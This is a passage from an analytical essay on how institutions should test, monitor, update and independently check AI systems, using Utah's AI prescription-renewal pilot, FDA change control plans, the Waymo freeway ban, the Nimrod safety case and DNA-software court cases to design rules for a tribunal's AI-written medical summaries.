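Utah was more specific in its later agreement with Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians have to agree with the system on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. The system could still pass the first stage with four disagreements, although the upper bound on its disagreement rate would then be about 3.6 percent.

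The state has since tightened Doctronic's conditions too. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the whole system could originally move to phase two after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own, and the office has to approve the move. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets are poor evidence about blood thinners. The state also removed two drugs from the list, one for headaches and one for irregular heartbeats.

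### What the first five months showed

The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9 percent, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases and usually agreed with the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 97 percent of the recommendations were approved by at least one physician.

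The 91 percent figure is more useful because second physicians reviewed only the disagreements, so their reviews could raise the rate but not lower it. They would presumably have objected to some of the approvals if they had rechecked those too. Neither figure would meet Legion's 98 percent threshold, though a physician who asks for a laboratory result has not necessarily found a dangerous error.

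The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new drug, they might not have known anything was missing. The state has begun an independent review. It also expects companies to publish how often physicians disagree with the AI alongside how often physicians disagree with each other, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*. That comparison would help show whether 9 percent is high.

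About three months after the launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, and Doctronic had rated every disagreement as minor-to-moderate risk or lower (*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office's status page). These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that unsupervised renewals are safe, because a physician had authorised every prescription. The office also had no robust evidence yet that patients benefit.

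### The dispute over loosening review

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned about it only after it started, and they argued that each renewal requires a clinical reassessment. The state refused, partly because a physician was still reviewing every case (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

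That answer is convincing for phase one, but it is harder to say what happens when review loosens. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began.

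Accounts of phase two differ. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a check on 10 percent of cases, but the contract requires physicians to review all of the next 1,000 patients, a difference of about 900 reviews. The state's published list of changes to the contract doesn't mention a reduction, so the article may be wrong.

The pilot also has an end date. Its first term ran to October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the office. The tribunal should copy this, because a permission that lapses unless renewed leaves the burden of proof with the deployer.

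### Why a showing expires

Doctronic's results also show how quickly evidence can go out of date. The system referred 28 percent of requests to a physician, and the physicians considered 31 percent of those referrals overcautious. Adam Oskowitz, a founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it eliminated only the overcautious referrals, the system would approve about 81 percent of requests instead of 72, and about one in nine approvals would be of a kind the published agreement rate doesn't cover. The contract's safety plan provides for regular updates but does not require a changed system to repeat phase one.

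Small edits can matter as much as deliberate retuning. Suppose tribunal members complain that the summaries are too long, and the contractor adds an instruction to keep them under two pages. The model is the same and the new summaries are easier to read, but the system now has to leave out more material, some of which may be critical.

A showing can become out of date even if nobody changes the system. In the earlier example, a tenth of the files were handwritten, with a critical error rate of 5 percent against about 0.6 percent for the rest. If the tribunal takes over appeals from a region where clinics still write by hand, and the handwritten share rises to a quarter, the overall rate rises from 1 percent to 1.7 percent. A change in the law can have the same effect. If a new rule makes it decisive whether a claimant can work at night, leaving this out of a summary becomes a critical error,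 even if it was reasonable before.

### The FDA's change control plans

Repeating the whole showing after every edit would be so expensive that deployers might stop making improvements. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how the FDA handles this for medical devices. The company submits a plan for future changes with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later make those changes without a new application.

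Brown and Szewczyk (2025) set out its three parts in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The first part describes each change, which must be specific, limited and verifiable. It also states how often updates may occur, whether they are automatic, and whether they apply everywhere or only at one site.

The second part explains how the company will make and test each change. The company describes the data it will use, including test data kept separate from the training data, and lists which parts of the model it may retrain. It sets the measures and pass marks in advance, and it has to check that improving one thing doesn't make others worse. It also explains how it will tell users, monitor the new version and decide when to go back to the old one.

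The third part is an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together, because five changes that are each harmless alone might cause harm when combined in one device.

If a change is in the plan and passes the planned tests, the company only has to document it. Otherwise, the company will usually need a new submission. Under a plan, for example, a company could retrain a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but not to add a new kind of prediction. It could also use a plan to extend a skin-lesion tool to more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard, but not to offer the tool to patients if the FDA had cleared it for clinicians.

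The guidance also limits one way standards could slip. A competitor whose predicate is a device with a plan must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later version updated under the plan. This protection is only partial, because an updated version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it separately.

The tribunal could ask for a similar plan. The contractor might be allowed to change the page layout after recording the change. It might also be allowed to edit instructions or move to a new model version after passing a 299-file test with no critical errors. The contractor would need to present new evidence before using the system to summarise children's files.

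Retesting can be much cheaper than the first test, because most of the cost is in reading the files. Once readers have listed the facts each summary must include, checking a new summary against the list might take 15 minutes instead of two hours (an invented figure). The test would then cost about $4,500 instead of $36,000. The tribunal can reuse files only if the contractor has never learned which summaries failed, and it should replace some files each time.

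Frequent updates also bring back the problem of repeated attempts. If a system is updated monthly and every version has an error rate of exactly 1 percent, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one of the year's 12 versions will wrongly pass. The plan should therefore limit the number of updates or make each test stricter.

### Updates the deployer did not choose

A change control plan depends on the company deciding when its product changes. The tribunal's contractor may not have that control, because the developer can replace the model behind the service the contractor licenses. In commentary on the Utah pilot, as described by TechTarget, Stanford professor Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change a tool after an institution has accepted it, and the changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did.

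The contractor's best protection is a contract that guarantees a fixed version of the model and several months' notice before the developer withdraws it. The contractor can then test the replacement while the old version is still running. If no supplier will agree to this, the contractor could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it. This model might be weaker, but the tribunal would at least get the one it tested.

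A tribunal that stays on one version also keeps that version's faults. If the developer discovers that someone can manipulate the model into revealing one claimant's details in another's summary, the tribunal shouldn't wait a month for a full test before installing a repair. The contract could allow an emergency update, provided that members read the files themselves until the new version passes the full test.

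The contractor also needs a way to notice changes the developer hasn't announced. It can record the version the developer reports for each summary, and rerun the same 50 files every week. Critical errors would be too rare in 50 files to reveal much. But if each file has 20 required facts, most of them minor, the contractor can check 1,000 facts. An increase from 10 missing facts to 30 would be a clear warning, even if some of the missing facts were clustered in the same files.

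### Checking 100 summaries a month

Some deterioration will come from changes that nobody knows about, so the tribunal also needs to monitor ordinary work. For example, readers could check 100 randomly chosen summaries a month against the files they summarize and raise an alarm if they find four or more critical errors.

If the true error rate is 1 percent, the chances of finding none, one, two or three errors are 36.6, 37.0, 18.5 and 6.1 percent. These add up to 98.2 percent, so a false alarm occurs in about 2 percent of months. If the true rate rises to 3 percent, those chances become 4.8, 14.7, 22.5 and 22.7 percent. The alarm then sounds in only about 35 percent of months, and the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.35, or nearly three months.

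The tribunal can shorten the wait by accepting more false alarms or paying for more reading.

| Monthly rule | False alarms at 1% | Alarms at 3% | Average wait at 3% | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 files, alarm at 3 errors | 8% of months | 58% of months | 1.7 months | $12,000 |
| 100 files, alarm at 4 errors | 2% of months | 35% of months | 2.8 months | $12,000 |
| 300 files, alarm at 8 errors | 1% of months | 68% of months | 1.5 months | $36,000 |

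With 20,000 files a year, the system writes about 1,667 summaries a month. At an error rate of 3 percent, it would produce about 142 summaries with critical errors before the second rule raised an alarm. If the rate only doubled to 2 percent, the alarm would take about seven months on average. If an update raised the rate to 10 percent, the alarm would almost certainly go off in the first month.

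A month without an alarm does not prove that the system meets the limit, because three errors in 100 would not trigger an alarm even though the upper bound on the error rate would be about 7.6 percent. The tribunal should also add up the results over several months. Three errors a month for three months makes nine in 300, which would happen less than half a percent of the time if the true rate were 1 percent.

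The tribunal should decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm. For example, members could go back to reading the files until the contractor passes a new test. If the tribunal had to prove that the system had become worse before it could stop using it, the burden of proof would shift from the contractor to the tribunal.

### Can monitoring replace some of the earlier proof?

The FDA has asked whether monitoring after sale could replace some of the proof required before it, and the answer depends partly on how much a test can predict. According to Medical Device Network, the agency's 2025 request for comments noted that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. This is a good reason to add monitoring, but it doesn't justify less testing before sale.

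The better argument is that waiting can also harm people. Suppose human readers make critical errors in 2 percent of files and the AI makes them in 0.5 percent. A 299-file test would take four readers about a month, and in that time the tribunal's usual process would produce about 25 more critical errors than the AI would have.

Now suppose the AI's true rate is 3 percent. If the tribunal skipped the test and relied on monthly checks, the AI would cause about 47 more errors than human readers before the alarm went off. If these were the only two possibilities, skipping the test would cause fewer errors on average if the chance of having the bad system was below about one in three. A tribunal with good reason to trust the system could find this a persuasive reason to skip the test.

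But 3 percent is a mild failure. At 10 percent, the AI would cause about 133 more errors than human readers in the first month, and skipping the test would be worse than running it if the chance of getting such a system were above about one in six. The calculation also assumes that the tribunal will check 100 files every month and stop using the AI as soon as the alarm sounds. Once the tribunal has cut its reading staff and depends on the summaries, it may do neither. A contractor also has a stronger reason to produce evidence before it wins the contract than after.

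Skipping the test also saves little money. Monitoring would cost about $34,000 on average before it revealed the 3 percent system, while a test, which the system would almost certainly fail, would cost $36,000. The tribunal would pay for nearly the same amount of reading, but the errors would occur in live appeals instead of files it had already decided, and most of the affected claimants would never learn that they had been part of the experiment.

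The trade seems reasonable when mistakes are minor, quick to notice and easy to reverse, but omissions from a medical summary are none of these. In most cases the tribunal can avoid the choice by having people check every early output before anyone relies on it, as Utah did in phase one. The tribunal would save no reading time during that stage, but it would get evidence from live cases without exposing claimants to unchecked summaries.

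### Withdrawing only part of a permission

An institution that grants permission in parts can withdraw one part and leave the rest in place. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, but they continued to carry passengers on city streets.

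*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The department was still right not to wait for a crash. A car moving among construction workers at freeway speed could kill someone, and the repeated incidents were evidence that Waymo's earlier fixes had not worked.

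Waymo's strong safety record doesn't show that its cars can handle freeway roadworks, because its published comparison leaves out freeways. Even a good freeway average could hide a failure that occurs only at roadworks. The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, so the company has to show that its next fix works.

The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. This was its second halt to freeway rides in the state this year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Stopping elsewhere was sensible, since cars that share software probably share the fault. The fault might also affect driving on city streets, which have roadworks too. Lower speeds make a mistake there less dangerous, but a partial withdrawal should cover every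 place where the fault could do serious harm, not just where someone first noticed it.

The tribunal could similarly stop using summaries of handwritten files while keeping them for typed ones. But if it found that the system was skipping pages in long files, it would also have to stop using summaries of long typed files. Either way, it would need enough trained readers to take the work back. If a tenth of its files are handwritten, that is 2,000 files a year, or 4,000 hours of reading, so it should keep at least two or three full-time readers for as long as it uses the system.

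## Assembling the evidence and having it checked

When the contractor asks for permission, it may have a test report, notes from a shadow run, a trial of how members use the summaries and a contract with its supplier. The tribunal could receive all of these and still not know whether they prove that members can rely on the summaries. Someone has to explain how the evidence fits together and what is missing.

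Engineers assemble evidence in an assurance case. They state a claim, break it into smaller claims that would together make it true, give the evidence for each, and list the doubts that remain. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case, and in some industries the law requires one. Operators of petrochemical plants, for example, have to submit one to their regulator (Sujan et al., 2016).

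### A short case for the tribunal

Suppose the contractor tested version 4 of its system on 628 files and found two critical errors. The contractor's main claim is that fewer than 1 in 100 of the summaries members rely on contain a critical error, and this depends on at least five smaller claims.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The readers' lists include every fact that could change a decision | A tribunal reader made each list, and a second reader checked 100 of them | Both may overlook the same kind of fact |
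| Version 4 makes critical errors in fewer than 1 percent of files like those in the test | Two errors in 628 files, so the upper bound is just under 1 percent | A system at the limit would pass about one time in 20 |
| The test files resemble the ones the tribunal will receive | The tribunal drew them at random from last year's appeals | The mix of files may change |
| Members will get summaries from version 4 | The supplier's contract fixes the version, and the contractor logs it for every summary | The supplier could make a change without announcing it |
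| Each summary covers everything in the file on the day of the decision | None | Unknown |

The last claim is easy to miss because the test files came from closed appeals and were already complete, so the test could not have shown it to be false. People will notice the gap only if they ask whether the main claim could be false even if the first four smaller claims were true. It could, because a claimant may send in a consultant's report a week after the system has written her summary. If a tenth of claimants send a late document, and one in five of those documents could change the decision, then 2 percent of summaries, twice the tribunal's limit, will lack something critical even if the system makes no errors.

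The contractor could fill the gap by rewriting each summary just before the hearing, or the tribunal could have members read late documents themselves. Either way, somebody would have to check that it happens.

A long case made of nearly certain claims can also be weaker than it looks, because small doubts add up. If the tribunal were 95 percent sure of each of the five claims, and the doubts were unrelated, it would be only about 77 percent sure that all five were true (0.95⁵).

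### What went wrong with the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted independently of them, according to the report of the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

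The inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). The people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left many hazards marked "Open" or "Unclassified". According to the inquiry's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE gave the impression at meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. This falsely reassured QinetiQ's representatives and the project team.

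Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argues that people who start writing a safety case by presuming the system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She also objects that engineers often write the case after they have finished the design, when little can change. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, reject the idea that people write them only at the end, but they accept that confirmation bias is a real risk.

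The contractor would have the same bias, since it wants the contract. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recommends that people writing a safety case also study why the system may be unsafe. The tribunal could pay someone to write the best argument against relying on the summaries, for a fee that doesn't depend on the outcome. That person might well have thought of late documents within an afternoon. The contractor should also draft its case before the test, so that any claim lacking evidence can still change what the test covers. The first page should give the number of unresolved doubts, a figure BAE Systems kept from its customer.

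The Nimrod inquiry found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. But Sujan et al. cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators. The tribunal should therefore value an assurance case mainly for the gaps it exposes, and keep judging the contractor by its test results.

### The Validity Case

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a similar document, the "Validity Case", for AI systems that make claims about people. Under this proposal, an institution must substantiate the claim it relies on, rely on the claim only as far as the evidence allows, and give the people affected an effective way to challenge and correct it.

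Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an employer whose model predicts which applicants would stay for a year. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject low scorers automatically. Even a perfect prediction would not show that these applicants lack diligence, because people also leave over working conditions or a better offer. The employer has also tested the model only on people it hired, who may differ from other applicants. They would make the employer drop the claim about diligence and hold off on automatic rejection until it had evidence for that policy.

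Medical summaries can go wrong in a similar way. If a doctor writes "possible drug reaction" and the summary has "drug allergy", the summary has turned a suspicion into a fact. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 100 emergency visits in which 42 percent of GPT-4's summaries contained invented information and 47 percent left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential for harm was low. Newer models probably do much better, but the study is still a good reason to count inventions, omissions and critical errors separately.

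Mukundan and colleagues also bar assessors from offsetting a serious weakness with high scores elsewhere. Suppose the tribunal scored each of the five claims out of 10 and required an average of 7. The contractor could score 9 on the first four and 0 on the last, and pass with 7.2, even though 2 percent of its summaries lacked a critical document. The rule is right whenever the main claim depends on every smaller claim, because a larger test on closed files, for example, does not address late documents. Combining scores makes more sense when two pieces of evidence support the same claim, such as two tests of one error rate. Assessors will disagree about which weaknesses are serious, which the proposal leaves to their judgement.

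Under the proposal, an institution must reword or withdraw a claim if the assessment finds that it has no defensible meaning. If the evidence is too thin, the institution must get more, narrow the use or not rely on the claim. If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may permit only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend the use and reconsider past decisions, which could be a lot of work. If the tribunal discovered the problem with late documents after eight months, it would have about 1,300 appeals to look at again.

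Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether Validity Cases lead to better decisions. They also warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself, so someone competent has to check it.

### Pickett and access to the code

An opponent has the strongest motive to find faults in a system but usually the least access to it. In 2017 a shooting in Jersey City killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl, and prosecutors charged Corey Pickett with murder. DNA from a revolver was unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so they sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele linked the DNA to Pickett. His lawyers asked for the program's source code.

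Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert view the code under supervision and on video, on the conditions that the expert take notes only by hand and owe an automatic $1,000,000 for any breach. Mark Perlin, its co-founder, said the program had about 170,000 lines, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. He meant this as a reason not to hand over the code, but the program's length also means that nobody could check it properly using only handwritten notes.

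In February 2021, the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ruled for the defendant in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need for the software's code can have it, along with test records, bug reports and change logs, under a court order that protects the company's secrets. One group supporting Pickett pointed out that the version used in his case was newer than every validation study the prosecution had cited, which is a serious gap even without the code.

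The court also relied on errors that reviewers had reportedly found in other DNA programs. The developers of one of these programs, STRmix, replied that several of the briefs had misdescribed their software (STRmix, 2021). In *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges* (2026), Cybergenetics counts more than 50 failed challenges to TrueAllele. That record is weak evidence of accuracy, as is the courts' long acceptance of fingerprints.

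A later murder case showed that access to code can achieve little without time and skill. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2025), the defence could inspect STRmix's code. One expert spent three days with it but could not build a working copy. The judge criticised him for not seeking more help from the developers, though the expert said he had asked their lawyer. A second expert got the help he needed and called the code professional, but he had skimmed most of it and examined only parts in detail. After twelve days of testimony and argument, the judge admitted the evidence. He also said that the prosecution had to prove STRmix reliable even if the defence had not proved it unreliable.

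A claimant at the tribunal would learn more from the contractor's instructions to the model, its version log and its full test results than from source code, since she could not learn what a language model leaves out of summaries by reading its weights. A group that represents claimants should also be able to run the system on files of its own choosing. The group could do this once on behalf of all claimants, whereas a single claimant could not afford to do it for one appeal.

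### The 737 MAX and delegated checking

Regulators can demand far more than an opponent can, but they often rely on the company they are checking. The FAA, for example, authorises some Boeing employees to do certification work on the agency's behalf. Between October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down, had acted on a false reading from a single sensor.

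Business Jet Traveler reports that one of these authorised employees had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not pass them on to the FAA. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the rules needed repair.

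The Democratic majority's staff wrote that report. We also can't tell from two crashes whether certification would have gone better without delegation. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anybody at the FAA, which is a good reason to use them. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the FAA sometimes overruled its own experts, so they were not a complete safeguard either.

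The tribunal can let the contractor run the system and keep the logs, but should not let it choose the test files, decide which errors are critical or declare that the system has passed. Any employee of the contractor who finds a problem should be able to report it directly to the tribunal.

### Choosing a checker

| Checker | Independence | Access | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent, such as a claimants' group | High, and it gains from finding faults | Little, unless the tribunal orders more | Varies, and it may have to hire an expert |
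| A regulator | High in law, lower if it depends on the companies it oversees | High, if the law lets it demand documents | Often good, but staff may be scarce |
| An assessor paid by the contractor | Low, if the contractor can choose and replace it | Whatever the contract allows | Usually good |
| The tribunal's own staff | Mixed, because the tribunal wants the savings | Full for the files, little for the model | Good on files, often weak on statistics and software |

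Mukundan and colleagues call for independent assessment when the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested or an institution's incentives threaten a credible review. The tribunal meets the first condition, and probably the third because the summaries would save it $2.4 million a year. It would do best to have its own readers grade the summaries, an outside assessor check the sampling and the argument, and a claimants' group look for failures that neither expected.

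The contractor can pay the assessor if the tribunal chooses the firm, fixes the fee beforehand and receives the report first. Even then, the assessor has to look at the underlying evidence. QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems, but it accepted that the work was complete without looking at that evidence.

A small audit reliably finds only large problems. Suppose the assessor rereads 60 of the test files, which costs $7,200. If the tribunal's readers had missed a critical error in 5 percent of files, the assessor would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the rate were 1 percent, which would still break the limit, the chance would be only 45 percent.

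### What only the developer can see

The contractor can't learn from testing alone whether the developer plans to change the model, which failures the developer already knows about, or whether the model was trained on files like those in the test.

The FDA has suggested a partial solution for medical devices. A developer could voluntarily file confidential information about its model with the agency in a "master file". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists possible contents, including the origin of the training data, known limitations and failures, health benchmark results, results for subgroups, and commitments about updates. A device company could then refer to the file in its own application without seeing it.

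Master files already exist for other products. The holder of a master file gives the applicant a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares the idea to the case of a capsule maker that wants to keep its ingredients secret from the drug companies it supplies, even though the regulator still needs to know them.

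The comparison works less well for a general-purpose model. A capsule does one job, but one model may summarise documents for a tribunal and answer questions about chest pain, so a file about the model can't show how well the model performs in either role. The FDA's proposal reflects this, since a master file would not clear the model for any use.

Secrecy also has a drawback. If the file records that the model tends to skip pages in very long documents, the FDA's reviewer can ask for a test of long documents, but the company that should have planned that test may never learn why the reviewer asked for it. The tribunal has no such reviewer, and a developer that files nothing breaks no rule. A master file seems useful for true trade secrets, such as how a developer trained its model, but developers should disclose known failures to everybody who builds on the model.

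The contractor can get some of this information through its contract. Besides the fixed version and notice of updates discussed earlier, Hall Render advises companies to review their audit rights and what happens after an incident. The tribunal's contractor should also ask for the developer's test results on long documents and a list of known failures. It also needs the developer to promise not to train on files sent through the developer's service, because otherwise the tribunal's secret test files could end up in the next model's training data.

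A small contractor may not have the bargaining power to get these terms. The tribunal could help by requiring them of every bidder, ideally together with other tribunals, so that a developer who refused would lose a larger market. If the developer still refuses, the contractor should list the missing information as a doubt in its assurance case rather than assume a favourable answer. The tribunal can address some doubts by limiting the use, for example by excluding very long files.

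### Can a small firm afford this?

Plaintiffs' lawyers objected to proposed Rule 707 partly because proof is expensive, and small contractors could object for the same reason. Even if the system were excellent, a tribunal with 200 files a year would save only $24,000 in reading time in the first year, less than the $36,000 cost of a 299-file test. A large firm could absorb the loss to win later contracts. The three main ways to reduce the cost each have a drawback.

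Tribunals could share a set of test files. Reading 628 files and listing the required facts would have a one-time cost of about $75,000. Checking each system's summaries, at 15 minutes per summary, would then cost about $9,400. If ten contractors split the $75,000, each would pay roughly $17,000 in total. This might particularly help small firms, because a good result on a common test could make up for their lack of reputation.

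A shared set is harder to keep secret and may fit individual tribunals less well. If ten contractors took the same test, the tribunals would have to be stricter about releasing only the overall result and replacing files. They would also need a lawful way to use confidential records. A set drawn from many tribunals may contain few of the handwritten notes that are common at one of them. The FDA is considering reusable tests and datasets for medical AI, but Lenz notes that it would pair them with the clinical confirmation described earlier.

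Reusing a validation study saves more work, because the new institution tests less or nothing, but forensic laboratories show why some local work is still necessary. In a brief in the Caneiro case, the State of New Jersey (2025) counted 89 laboratory systems using STRmix by November 2024, and described how the US Army's laboratory had completed its own validation before using the program in casework. In a 2016 New York murder case, a judge excluded STRmix's results. One of the program's developers told the court that he recommended in-house validation, which nobody had done. This account of the New York case comes from a competitor, Cybergenetics, in *TrueAllele solves 1963 Winnebago cold case using “inconclusive” DNA*.

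Mukundan and colleagues sensibly hold that evidence from a provider can reduce duplication, but that the deployer still has to justify its own use. Counting the insurer's test at half weight, as in the earlier Bayesian example, would save the tribunal about $18,000, but it would mean relying on a judgement that the two sets of files are alike.

Lighter duties are appropriate when mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. If the contractor only drafted appointment letters, the tribunal might tolerate errors in up to 5 percent of them, and 59 test cases without an error could establish that the rate is no higher. In exchange, the tribunal would give up protection against moderately common errors. Deployers have an incentive to describe their uses as minor, so the institution should decide how serious the stakes are, and decide again if the use changes. Even when the stakes are low, the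 deployer should state the use, record the version and provide a way to report mistakes.

These remedies will not be enough for every small contractor. If the files are few, the stakes are high and no other tribunal has a comparable test, the proof may cost too much. The tribunal should then keep reading the files itself, even if this means turning away a good product, because omitting a consultant's letter harms a claimant just as much when the contractor is small.
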